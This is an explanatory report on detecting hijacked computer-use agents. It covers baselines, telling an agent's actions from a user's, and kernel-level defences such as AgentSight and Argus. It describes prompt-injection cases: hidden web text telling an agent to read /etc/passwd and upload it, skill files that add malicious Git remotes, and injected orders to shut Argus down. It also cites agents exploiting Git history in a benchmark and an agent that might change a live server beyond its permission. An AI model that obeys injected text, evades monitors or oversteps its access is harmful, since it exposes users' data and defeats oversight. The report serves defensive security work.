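Two signals, each with a weight of 0.5, raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. Reducing the weight of common signals cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day, and the system still found 62% of the attacks.

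This approach might suit agents, because common oddities such as running without permission prompts would soon raise little suspicion. But the same behaviour would also raise little suspicion in a hijacked agent.

Canale also calls the simulation's positive results best cases, because the simulation logs every part of the company. One of the best combined detectors found 97% of the attack types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but only 30% of those added later. On a real set of login records, Canale's detectors found the testers' intrusion only once within the limit of ten false alarms.

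### When tasks vary too much

A coding agent might fix a spelling mistake in the morning and move a whole project to a new framework in the afternoon. If the clean period contains both kinds of task, the standard deviation is large, so the detector misses moderately unusual attacks. If it contains only small tasks, the first large one raises an alarm.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of Claude Code sessions, including 1,225 harmless ones. Half of the harmless sessions started seven programs or fewer, but one in a hundred started 63 or more. A threshold of 25 programs would have flagged up to a tenth of the harmless sessions.

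Keeping a separate baseline for each kind of task helped Chen and colleagues' write baseline only a little. The system-call detector STIDE flagged nearly every clean run even with a separate profile for each kind of work.

Splitting the data also leaves less of it for each baseline. Chen and colleagues had only 35 to 51 training runs for each kind of work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly on each class of scenario to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. This would provide more data, but a company would still have to classify each real session, which may be hard if a user asks for a bug fix, a database query and a summary of their email in one conversation.

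### When the agent changes

Updating an agent can suddenly make an accurate baseline wrong. If a new version of the coding agent in the example also wrote tests for its code, it might produce 17 files in a typical session. The old baseline would then flag more than half of its sessions, even though they were harmless.

King and colleagues tested a more drastic change. They trained detectors on Claude Code sessions running Claude Haiku 4.5, then applied the detectors to a small Python agent running Mistral's Devstral 2. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless session, which is 0.5 for guessing.

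Three of the four detectors scored between 0.842 and 0.998, but the fourth scored 0.662. The researchers traced most of that failure to one feature, the number of paths the agent used in the temporary files folder. Claude Code wrote files there in every session, while the new agent didn't use the folder in 57% of its sessions.

An ordinary update changes less than replacing the whole agent, and these detectors had learned from labelled attacks as well as clean sessions. But an update that changed how an agent handled temporary files could cause the same kind of failure.

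A detector can also get worse while its AUROC stays high. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files. In one later month it flagged 0.62% of them, although the AUROC never fell below 0.998. A company should therefore track how many alarms a detector raises, not only how well it ranks attacks.

*RADE* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of test requests after each update and measuring how often the outcome changes:

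D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering it or passing it to a person. If 30 of 1,000 outcomes change, D is 3%, and someone can inspect those 30. A high D isn't necessarily a fault, because the changes may be improvements. D also misses changes within the same type of outcome, such as a different answer to the same question.

A company could use the same method to compare the files that two versions of an agent write and the addresses they contact, then adjust the baseline before staff get the new version. This is harder for outside tools that can change without notice. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that compares a tool's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and uses a language model to rate the drift from 1 to 5. The system doesn't treat a change alone as malicious, since a tool may have a good reason to contact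 a new domain.

Frequent retraining keeps a baseline up to date, but each new training period is another chance for an attack to become part of it.

### When the clean period wasn't clean

Suppose the last of the five training sessions was a hijacking in which the agent altered 60 files, not 14. The mean rises to 19.2 and the standard deviation to 22.9. If the attacker does the same thing again, the session scores only 1.8 and raises no alarm.

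With more training data, a single bad session does less damage. If a share p of the training sessions have the same extreme value, far above all the others, another session like them scores about:

z = √((1 − p) / p)

This falls below 2 only when p is more than one fifth, so a rare attack with extreme values should still stand out. Baselines that flag new events are much more fragile. If a hijacked agent contacts the attacker's server even once during training, the baseline won't flag later connections to that address as new.

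Long intrusions make it difficult to find a clean period. Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years, so a baseline recorded on one of them in any of those months would have come from a compromised network. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) assumes a short clean period for its detector and acknowledges that this is a problem if a company already suspects a compromise. It suggests recording normal activity in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or reusing profiles from similar systems. A sandbox makes misuse less likely, but its tasks may be less varied than real work, which would lead to more false alarms later.

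*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a way to find misbehaviour without examples of it, by looking for behaviour much more common in one group of runs than in others. The method revealed that the coding benchmark Commit0 had left projects' Git history where agents could exploit it. After a fix, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

A company could compare teams or agent versions in the same way, without assuming that any of them was clean. But the comparison would miss an attack that affected every group equally. *Hodoscope* also demonstrates the method on benchmark runs, not on employees' computers.

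### When a person and an agent share an account

If an agent runs under its user's account, the account's baseline mixes two very different patterns. Suppose the user writes 2 files an hour when working alone, and the agent writes 40. If each works half the time, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 19. A detector with a threshold two standard deviations above the mean would not flag any hour with fewer than 59 files, even though 50 would be extraordinary for the user and high for the agent.

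The mixture also depends on how much the user relies on the agent. An employee who starts delegating most of their work will appear to change their habits, just as they would if someone had stolen their account.

King and colleagues avoided the problem by running each agent session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own list of processes. In a check of 30 sessions with 8,240 recorded events, no event ended up in the wrong session's log. But their method does not cover agents started directly on a shared computer, agents already running when monitoring begins, or agents, such as Cursor, that are built into code editors or desktop applications.

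Canale measured the opposite error, in which a detector treats one actor as two. Without a list of which device belonged to whom, the system could not combine evidence from a person's laptop and their account, and false alarms rose by 64%. This shows that a detector can get much worse when it attributes activity to the wrong entity, though not how much a shared account reduces a detector's accuracy.

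Giving the agent its own account is the simplest remedy. A company that can't do this could build the baseline from the agent's process and its child processes instead of from the account, but this would miss work the agent hands to a program outside its process tree.

### When the harmful act looks normal

Even a clean, up-to-date baseline for the right entity can't detect an attack whose measurements are ordinary. King and colleagues compared their harmless sessions with 1,358 malicious ones:

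| Feature | Sessions | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs started | Harmless | 7 | 24 | 63 |
| Programs started | Malicious | 7 | 26 | 23,453 |
| Outside addresses contacted | Harmless | 11 | 13 | 40 |
| Outside addresses contacted | Malicious | 11 | 20 | 41 |

The harmless and malicious sessions have the same medians and differ mainly in the extremes. A threshold of 63 program starts would have flagged about 1% of the harmless sessions and at most 10% of the malicious ones. The malicious sessions that started thousands of programs probably include the attacks the researchers designed to exhaust the computer's resources, which are among the easiest to notice.

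*AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that applies fixed rules to an agent's system calls. In one experiment, the researchers hid attacks in skill files, which give a coding agent instructions for particular tasks. Every attack that the tool missed used a script to add a malicious "remote", an address to which Git can send code, to the project's Git settings. Developers routinely add remotes. The agent never sent anything to the malicious address, so there was no suspicious upload to detect. The paper suggests a custom rule that flags a new remote when the task gives no reason to add one.

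Attackers can also deliberately imitate normal behaviour.

Combining several features can reveal more than using any one alone, and the most useful records depend on the attack. King and colleagues' detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.976 on thefts hidden in logging when they used operating-system records, but only 0.586 when they used the agent's session record and tool descriptions. For attacks that planted misleading references in material the agent looked up, they averaged 0.906 with the session record and tool descriptions, but 0.703 with operating-system records. These detectors were trained on examples of the same kinds of attack, which a defender relying on a baseline would not have.

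### Do profiles tied to identity help?

Yan and colleagues built ProvAgent, a detector designed to learn what each named program normally does. A web server and a file-search tool are both processes, but reading thousands of files is normal only for the search tool. ProvAgent therefore groups processes by program name, files by file name and connections by port number.

It works in four steps:

1. It builds a graph of which processes, files and connections interacted.
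2. A neural network turns each item's behaviour into a point in space. Training moves points with the same identity closer together and points with different identities further apart.
3. For each identity c, it calculates the centre of the harmless points, μ_c, and a radius, R_c, that encloses nearly all of them. In the best-performing setting, the radius encloses at least 98%.
4. It flags a new item at point z if ‖z − μ_c‖ > R_c, meaning that the item is too far from the centre for its own identity. It also flags the item if the centre of another identity is closer.

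If a process named nginx, a web server, behaves like the search tool find, the analyst learns that the process is unusual and which program it resembles.

Yan and colleagues tested ProvAgent on recordings from DARPA, a US defence research agency that had hired attackers to break into monitored computers. The table compares ProvAgent with three alternatives on one set of these recordings, THEIA E3, which contained 118 attack-related items and 699,177 harmless ones.

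| Detector | Attack items found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvAgent | 71 | 6,574 | 1.1% |
| Flash | 22 | 32,082 | 0.07% |
| MAGIC | 115 | 394,906 | 0.03% |
| Orthrus | 8 | 0 | 100% |

ProvAgent found more than three times as many attack items as Flash, with about a fifth of the false alarms. Even so, about 99% of ProvAgent's alarms were false. The researchers attribute most false alarms to programs with similar system calls, such as mv, which moves files, and sleep, which waits.

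A second stage uses language models to investigate the alarms. In one THEIA attack, this stage started from 4 genuine traces of the attack. It found 16 of the 17 known traces with GPT-5.2, but only 9 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A few correct alarms can therefore be useful even if they identify only part of an attack, as long as something can separate them from the false ones.

These recordings date from 2018, before computer-use agents existed. A profile for bash or python.exe would probably be much too broad on a machine where an agent uses those programs for everything. A profile tied to the agent's name could expose malware posing as claude.exe, since a password thief is unlikely to behave like a coding agent for long. It would be less useful against a hijacked agent, which may do the kinds of things Claude Code usually does.

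### How test design inflates results

Published accuracy figures for detectors like ProvAgent can also be misleading. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, identify several common causes:

- Researchers choose the alarm threshold, or the best version of a model, after seeing the test results. A company can't do this with attacks that haven't happened yet.
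- They split the data at random, so training includes activity from after some of the test events. The detector then never has to cope with changes over time.
- They report a single training run, which may have been a lucky one.

Guerra and colleagues retested three published detectors and one of their own, Theseus, on four sets of DARPA recordings. They tested on data from a later period, chose thresholds without using that data, and repeated each training run five times. They also left processes that later turned malicious in the training data, because a real defender would not have known to remove them.

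One comparison baseline was a simple list of every program name and path that appeared in training, with anything not on the list flagged. It achieved the best F1 score on all four datasets. On THEIA it scored 0.273, compared with 0.251 for Theseus and 0.097 for Velox, the best of the published detectors. The other two published detectors, Orthrus and Magic, scored zero. Magic ranked most attack processes above most harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.976, but it put no attack processes above its alarm threshold.

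Lowering Theseus's threshold to 60% of its original value raised its average F1 score on THEIA from 0.251 to 0.623. The researchers reported this as a sensitivity test, but anyone who had chosen the threshold after seeing the test results could have presented 0.623 as the main result. Theseus's original score also had a standard deviation of 0.186 across the five runs, so a single run could have looked far better or worse.

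ProvAgent's results aren't directly comparable with those of Guerra and colleagues, who didn't test it and used different labels for the THEIA data. Yan and colleagues compared ProvAgent's settings by counting correct and false alarms on CADETS E3, one of their test datasets. If they chose the final settings this way, ProvAgent's results on that dataset may be too favourable, though its THEIA results would be less affected.

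The simple list's success depends on attackers bringing in unfamiliar programs. Guerra and colleagues warn that attackers can evade the list by living off the land, or using tools already on the machine. A hijacked agent can also evade it by using the programs it always uses. A detector could therefore do well on these recordings and still be nearly useless against prompt injection.

### Where baselines should work best

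Baselines should work best for an agent with one narrow job, a fixed set of destinations and its own account. For example, an agent might read supplier invoices from one mailbox every night and enter them in one accounting system. It would have little reason to start PowerShell or to contact any other address except its model provider's. Its tasks would vary little, its activity wouldn't be mixed with anyone else's, and the company could retest it on the same old invoices after each update.

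A fixed rule can enforce the list of destinations, so a baseline is more useful for quantities that vary within limits, such as how many invoices the agent reads in a night.

Canale measured something similar for ordinary accounts in a simulation. When the evidence appeared in only one log, no detector that kept false alarms within the limit caught attackers copying large amounts of data. Canale then added narrow baselines, including one for how many rows each account normally read from each database table at each hour. These found 29 of the 39 attacks without adding false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 attacks that copied unusual amounts of data between storage systems.

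This supports narrow baselines, but Canale designed them after seeing which attacks the other detectors had missed, and tested them only in the simulation. The accounts belonged to simulated people and services rather than computer-use agents, so the result doesn't establish a false-positive rate for an agent like the invoice agent. To measure that rate, a company could fix the threshold in advance, run such an agent for several months, and count the false alarms before and after a model update.

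## Does knowing who started an action, and for what task, settle the matter?

The invoice agent has its own account and a single job, so an analyst can see from the logs who acted and roughly why. But most agents on employees' computers share the employee's account and do whatever the employee asks that day. If Word changes a budget on such a computer, or a shell opens a file of passwords, the analyst has to work out whether the employee or the agent did it, and whether the task called for it.

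### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

Security Risk Advisors (SRA), a security consultancy, published a method for this in May 2026. SRA's *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) explains that an agent often works through its user's usual applications, and that the records of Microsoft's EDR product, Defender, have no field showing that an agent was responsible. An employee who deleted a database could therefore blame the agent, and if an attacker took over the agent, an analyst could mistake the attacker's actions for the employee's.

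Agent makers keep their own logs, but some of these logs contain little more than the prompts. SRA prefers endpoint telemetry because it doesn't depend on the agent under investigation to report its own behaviour.

The method adds up points from several kinds of evidence. SRA's *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026) lists the points for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work:

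- Known programs: 35 points for the file name claude.exe, 30 for Anthropic as the company name, and more for command-line options that Cowork uses.
- Process tree: 40 points for the Claude process itself, 25 for its child, 15 for a grandchild and 8 for a great-grandchild.
- Time: 20 points for an event within 5 minutes of a Claude process, 12 within 15 minutes and 5 within 45.
- Shared files and sessions: 25 points if Claude handled the same file in the previous 30 minutes, 15 for the same user and login session, and 15 if the file is in a folder that Claude was allowed to use.
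- Network: 35 points for a connection to an AI company.

The method subtracts 60 points for programs that usually cause noise, such as updaters and OneDrive, and 50 for activity in the session that Windows reserves for system services. The total, which can't go below 0 or above 100, places each event in one of five categories:

| Category | Score | Typical event |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI, local | 90–100 | Claude itself changes a file |
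| Direct AI, network | 80–100 | Claude contacts an AI company or Microsoft 365 |
| AI-mediated | 50–79 | Another program, such as Word, changes a file that Claude recently handled |
| Weak / review | 30–49 | There is some evidence, but too little to decide |
| Background | Below 30 | An updater or system service does its usual work |

Suppose Cowork starts at 10:00 and reads budget.docx from a folder that an employee has shared with it. At 10:03 it opens the file in Word by clicking on the screen, changes a figure and saves. The employee then corrects a typo in the same file at 10:20. In both cases the program that changes the file is Word, and the points come out like this:

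| Evidence | Agent's edit at 10:03 | Employee's edit at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude recently handled the file | 25 | 25 |
| Same user and session | 15 | 15 |
| Folder shared with Claude | 15 | 15 |
| Time since Claude started | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 75 | 60 |
| Category | AI-mediated | AI-mediated |

Both edits get the same label, and if the employee had corrected the typo at 10:04, the scores would have been identical. SRA acknowledges that a person can trigger this label and advises companies not to raise automatic alerts on it. The label can help an analyst reconstruct a morning's work, but it can't prove who changed the budget.

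Clicks and keystrokes are hard to trace because they don't start a process. If Cowork had changed the file with a script, the script would have appeared in the process tree under Claude. Because Cowork used the screen, an analyst using this method has to guess the source of the change from files and times.

Background services cause the opposite error. When OneDrive uploads a file the agent just edited, the upload could score the same 75 points, but SRA deducts 60 because OneDrive is a noisy program. The remaining 15 points put the upload in the background category, which analysts don't see. SRA found the number of false positives "ugly" without these deductions, but doesn't publish error rates with or without them.

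Cowork runs in a small virtual machine, so its activity may appear on the host computer only under vmwp.exe, the Windows program that runs such machines. SRA gives that program 20 points if it accesses a folder that Claude may use. To see which commands ran inside the virtual machine, a company would have to collect telemetry from there as well.

Matching by time can also mix up two Claude sessions on one computer. SRA suggests linking events to the process that started each session, which should tell the two agents apart. It wouldn't distinguish an agent from an employee typing in the same document.

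The method also gives 65 points for the file name and company name alone, so an analyst should check the program's signature before using the score.

### What discovery and separate accounts add

SRA recommends reviewing its list of Claude's command-line options every quarter, because Anthropic keeps adding new ones. Microsoft now maintains its own list of agents. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) describes a preview in which Defender found more than 20 types of local agent, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop. The feature became generally available on 29 October (Microsoft, *Now generally available*, 2026).

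For each agent, Defender shows the user, the device, the tools connected to it and whether it approves its own actions. Defender also maps what the user's identity can access. In Shteinberg's example, ChatGPT Desktop has no cloud permissions of its own, but it could access stored data and an encryption key through the Amazon cloud account of the computer's user.

Microsoft's list of agents helps in judging how much damage a hijacking could do, but it doesn't attribute individual actions. It counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears as a single entry. The list also consists of known products, so an employee's homemade script might be detected only through the model service it contacts.

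Giving the agent its own Windows account would make attribution much easier. The edit at 10:03 would appear under the agent's account and the one at 10:20 under the employee's, so the analyst wouldn't need a score.

In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft introduced separate accounts for agents that act on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes the contained workspace where each agent uses its own account. An administrator has to switch the feature on. According to *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, this enables it for everyone who uses the device.

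Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced isolated sessions for agents. Each session has its own account, and Windows attributes everything done in the session to that account. The first release was to support only non-interactive sessions, so it wouldn't help with an agent that needs to click on a desktop.

Coding agents, by contrast, run in the user's own session, according to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*. It says that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, "will help" distinguish their actions from the user's. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 announcement, still listed this feature as coming soon.

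The table shows how far along these features were by late 2026. The containers it lists limit which files and network addresses a program can use.

| Feature | Status | Separates agent from user? |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's agent discovery | Generally available since 29 October | No, it lists agents |
| Accounts in the agent workspace | Experimental and off by default | Yes |
| Containers for agents' processes | Generally available in October | Not by account |
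| Isolated sessions with their own accounts | Preview announced in June | Yes |
| Entra labels for agents in the user's session | Announced as coming soon | That is the aim |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available by June | Yes, on separate cloud computers |

The last row shows the cleanest solution. Microsoft reserves these cloud computers for agents, which have their own identities and never reuse a person's credentials. But an employee who wants help with files on a laptop would first have to make those files available to the cloud computer.

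Company-wide controls were also new. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026), published on 17 November, describes a policy that lets administrators limit agents' containers. At first the policy covered only process containers, beginning with GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A company whose developers used coding agents under their own accounts therefore still relied mainly on process trees and timing to attribute actions.

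Even knowing exactly who started an action, and for what task, wouldn't expose a hijacked agent. Hand (2025), who writes for a security company, argues in *The Era of Semantic Security* that defenders also need to know whether the user asked for the access and what happened to the data afterwards.

### Linking a model's answers to system events

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that records both what an agent and its model exchange and what the agent then does. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight works in four steps:

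1. It attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's network traffic, and copies the prompts and answers in readable form. The agent itself needs no changes.
2. It records process starts, file access and connections by the agent and its descendants.
3. It links each answer to the events that follow. An event may come from the same process tree, occur within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the answer, or contain a file name, command or web address from it.
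4. It gives the linked record to a second language model, which looks for actions that don't fit the agent's goal and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

The researchers tested this on one prompt injection. They asked an agent to download and build a software project whose README pointed to a web page. Hidden text on the page instructed the agent to read /etc/passwd, a list of the computer's user accounts, and send it to an outside server as if this were part of the build. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the session a high attack score because the upload didn't fit the stated goal.

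This shows the method can work, but one attack isn't enough to establish a true-positive rate, and the researchers didn't measure a false-positive rate on harmless sessions. The attack was also fairly easy to judge, since building a program rarely requires sending a list of user accounts to a stranger.

With AgentSight running, Claude Code took only 2.9% longer on average (3.4% for studying a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project). The comparison for each task used three runs with AgentSight and three without. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much time or money the second model's analysis takes. That analysis runs separately and doesn't block anything, so the file could be gone before anyone reads the explanation.

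### Holding an action until something authorises it

Argus, a newer defence for Linux, can stop an action before it takes effect. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe how it compares what an agent does with what its user asked for:

1. Argus finds the user's request in the agent's messages to its model. It accepts text as the user's only if the same text also arrived on the command line that started the agent, from the keyboard or through another approved input. Text from a web page fails this check.
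2. A language model that sees only the request lists the files and hosts it names, and whether the user wants to read, change or delete each file. Argus discards any right to change or delete a file unless words in the request support it. The agent may also change files in its working folder and use services on a company list, such as PyPI.
3. Argus holds risky operations until something authorises them. These include sending data over the network, changing files outside the permitted folders and deleting files that existed before the session. The agent can read files without waiting, but Argus checks reads of sensitive ones afterwards.
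4. If a process opens a file of passwords or keys, Argus marks it. The mark spreads to its child processes, the files it writes and any process that reads from it. A marked process can send data without further review only to hosts that the request named.
5. A second language model judges what the fixed checks can't authorise. Argus lets a held operation proceed only if this model approves it with a confidence of at least 0.7.
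6. If the operation fails, Argus kills the process responsible and its children. The agent sees that the command failed and can try something else. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

Kashyap and colleagues built a test set of 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, in which an agent ran real shell commands. They tried each scenario five times with four models and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. Each attack left evidence, such as a particular file, so the researchers could check the outcome without relying on Argus's alerts.

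The counts in this table follow from the success rates they report for each type of attack:

| Model | Attacks that worked without Argus | Attacks that worked with Argus | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 of 111 (97%) | 49 of 111 (44%) | 0 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 111 (56%) | 31 of 111 (28%) | 2 of 43 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 of 111 (8%) | 0 of 111 | 0 of 43 |
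| GLM-5.2 | 63 of 111 (57%) | 41 of 111 (37%) | 12 of 43 (28%) |

The table leaves out 15 attack scenarios in which the injected text contained an instruction to shut Argus down, and no agent managed to do so. The paper's overall figure for GPT-5.1 with Argus, 38.9%, includes those scenarios, but its figure without Argus does not, so the two aren't quite comparable.

Across the four models, Argus halved the number of successful attacks, from 242 to 121. The paper's headline figure, an average defence success rate of 74.1%, is more impressive because it also counts attacks the models refused on their own. Without Argus, the average was about 45%.

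Argus worked best when an attack required a conspicuous action. With GPT-5.1, all 15 attacks that planted commands in documentation worked without Argus, and none worked with it. Attacks hidden in files, web pages and search results were much harder to stop. Across the three models other than Opus, 133 of 135 such attacks worked without Argus, and 88 still worked with it. Kashyap and colleagues explain that these attacks use file reads, searches and web requests, which legitimate tasks also need.

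Stricter control can also get in the way of legitimate work. In tests on GPT-5.1, the agent completed only 77.0% of its tasks with CaMeL, which restricts an agent's tool calls before they run, compared with 98.2% with Argus. CaMeL also prevented fewer of the attacks, 54.8% compared with 61.1%. Averaged over the four models, Argus lowered task completion by 0.7 percentage points.

Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent. Kashyap and colleagues don't report how long operations wait when Argus holds them. That delay could matter more to users, because some operations wait for a language model's verdict.

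### The same password file under two tasks

Suppose a project folder contains a settings file called .env, which holds the password for a test account. An agent runs this command to print the file:

```
cat .env
```

In one session the user asks the agent to "fix the login test", and in another to "summarise this web page". The sensor records the same program reading the same file both times.

| | "Fix the login test" | "Summarise this web page" |
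|---|---|---|
| Possible reason for the read | The test logs in with this password, which may be missing or out of date | None that follows from the request |
| What would fit the task next | Running the test against the project's own server | Writing the summary |
| What would be alarming next | Sending the password to an unrelated host | Sending the password anywhere |

AgentSight's second model would receive the request along with the read, so it could reasonably accept the first session and flag the second. Argus would at first treat both sessions the same way. The .env file is on its list of sensitive files and neither request names it, so Argus would allow the read, query its second model about it and mark the process. Neither paper tests this pair, so these outcomes are inferred from the designs.

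The task makes the read in the second session suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the first session is safe. An agent that encountered a prompt injection while fixing the test could read .env for a good reason and then send the password to an attacker, so the analyst would still have to trace where the data went.

Following the data could also miss the theft in the second session. Argus grants a single permission for contacting a host, which covers both downloading from it and uploading to it. Because the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent would have permission to contact the page's site. If the password went back to that same site, the destination wouldn't reveal the theft, and Argus would have to rely on its second model's assessment of the read.

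### Where the task leaves doubt

Many requests are much vaguer than "fix the login test". A user who asks an agent to "get this project working" names no files or hosts, so almost any command could be part of the job.

When a request is vague, Argus has to rely on the working folder, the company's list and its second model. The working folder can allow too much. If a user starts the agent in their home folder, the agent is allowed to change almost anything there, including the shell settings that the Nx malware altered, unless the company has listed those files as sensitive. Permissions also build up over a conversation, because new messages can add permissions but never remove them. If the user asks the agent in the morning to empty a folder, it can still delete files from that folder in the afternoon.

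Other requests are clear but require unplanned steps. The login test might fail because of an outdated package, and the error message might link to instructions on a site that neither the user nor the company has named. The agent would get that address from text it had read, just as a hijacked agent gets an attacker's address. In the Argus tests with GLM-5.2, all five harmless tasks involving web pages raised an alarm. Kashyap and colleagues attribute the model's false positives on web tasks to addresses the agent discovered as it worked.

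A detour can also help with the task and still be forbidden. *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may need to read the production server's configuration, and might decide that changing it is the quickest way to finish. A second model that compares this change with the request could find it relevant, even though the developer never meant to let the agent change the live server. Often, one can tell from the request only whether an action helps with the task, not whether the agent has permission to take it.

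Comparing actions with the task is least useful when the real user asks for something harmful. If an employee tells an agent to send the customer list to a private address, sending it matches the request exactly. Argus treats the user's request as trustworthy, and Kashyap and colleagues exclude malicious user instructions from the threats it is meant to stop.

Fifteen scenarios placed the malicious instruction directly in the user's task. GPT-5.1 carried out all 15 without Argus and 14 with it. The other three models carried out none with Argus, but without it the two Claude models had already refused all 15 and GLM-5.2 had carried out only three.

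In such a case, who acted matters again, because a record that the request came from the employee's keyboard would make it hard for the employee to blame the agent. But malware can pose as the user too. Argus accepts text from the command line that starts an agent, so it could have mistaken a prompt from the Nx malware for the victim's request. The process tree would have been better evidence of where the prompt came from.

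Sometimes the task is missing from the records. AgentSight and Argus both attach to shared encryption libraries, but some agents have encryption built into the program. With those agents, Argus can still take the request from the keyboard, but AgentSight would probably have no prompts or answers. Argus also follows only one process tree, so it can't follow work that one agent passes to another running separately. It doesn't cover browser agents' actions on a page either, and SRA's method has the same gap.

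Microsoft Defender reads the prompts in another way, through hooks, which are points where an agent's maker lets outside software inspect and stop an action. It scans the user's prompts, the agent's pending tool calls and their results. The June 2026 preview worked with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. It is meant to find injected instructions and dangerous actions, a narrower job than checking every action against the user's request. It can't inspect agents without hooks.

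All these systems read what employees type to their agents. A prompt may contain unpublished results, a medical question or a complaint about a manager, and tool results may contain customers' data. AgentSight copies everything that passes between the agent and its model, then gives a linked record to another model.

Argus is more selective about what it uses. It discards the agent's standing instructions and the login details in each message, and derives permissions only from the user's words. But it still logs the conversation for later investigations. In the tests, its second model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which received the user's request along with file names and commands. A company with the same setup whose agents run on Claude would send parts of its employees' work to a second AI company.

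## What should a defender do when the evidence does not decide?

A defender can act without being certain that an attacker has hijacked an agent. The choice of response depends on how likely an attack is, how much damage it could do, and how disruptive it would be to interrupt an agent that hasn't been hijacked. A precaution that causes little disruption can make sense even when the alarm is almost certainly false.

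### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that an alarm is a real attack, L_false the loss from a needless intervention, and L_miss the loss from a missed attack. Intervening has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and waiting has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Intervening is therefore better when:

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

Suppose p is 0.07%, as in the earlier example with one hijacking in 10,000 sessions. Suppose also that a missed attack does 1,000 units of harm, a needless shutdown of the agent does 1, and a needless restriction of its credentials does 0.1.

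| Response | Threshold | Worth doing at p = 0.07%? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the agent down | 1 / 1,001 ≈ 0.1% | No |
| Restrict its credentials | 0.1 / 1,000.1 ≈ 0.01% | Yes |

Ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of 0.7 units, less than the loss from the shutdown but more than the loss from the restriction.

This assumes that either step would prevent the whole loss. A credential restriction often wouldn't, because the agent may already have copied the data or may not need that credential for the attack. If a step prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold becomes L_false / (L_false + e × L_miss). In the example, the restriction is still worthwhile if it prevents at least 14% of the loss.

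The costs are invented, and there don't seem to be published estimates for computer-use agents. A company can still check how much its answer depends on its guesses. In this example, the shutdown would become worthwhile if a missed attack cost 2,000 units instead of 1,000, and the restriction would be worthwhile for any attack costing more than about 143 units.

### From recording to isolation

Between ignoring an alarm and disconnecting a computer, a defender has several options:

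| Response | What it can prevent | Cost if the agent is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Record more | Nothing directly, but it preserves evidence | Storage, analysts' time and employees' privacy |
| Ask the user | Actions that the user recognises as wrong | An interruption, and less attention to the next question |
| Withdraw a credential | Further use of one account or service | Tasks that need it fail until someone restores it |
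| Pause the agent | Further actions by the agent | The agent's work stops |
| Isolate the machine | Most contact with other computers | The user's online work stops too |

Recording also lets a defender find out how often the other responses would be needless. Canale and Soulis recommend running a new detector silently at first, so that a company can measure false alarms before interrupting anyone.

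Withdrawing a credential can stop a suspect client quickly without interrupting others. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock records service on Google Cloud and gave a scripted attacker a valid access token. When the attacker logged in to a decoy server, an alert made the service refuse the attacker's requests. The first refusal came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement in a small lab, and it relied on each client having its own identity. If an agent uses its user's account, withdrawing the credential also locks out the user.

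Blocking one action is milder than pausing the whole agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks Claude's riskier actions before they run. When it blocks one, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops Claude and refers the matter to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

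The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. If errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 legitimate calls would have at least one false block. This would be a serious problem if each block ended the session, but the agent usually only has to retry. A hijacked agent can retry too, so the limit on blocks matters.

Isolating the machine is the most disruptive step. LeMagIT's *Protection du poste de travail* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft was preparing to automate isolation in Defender for Endpoint. Isolation can stop an intruder from moving to other machines, but the attacker can still use a stolen password from elsewhere. An analyst who suspects theft therefore has to change the password as well. There seem to be no measurements of how much needless isolation harms a company whose staff use agents.

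### Rules that apply whoever acted

Some actions are dangerous enough to block without first working out who or what is behind them. Sophos' rule against decrypting browser credentials works this way, and a company could block new startup programs in the same way.

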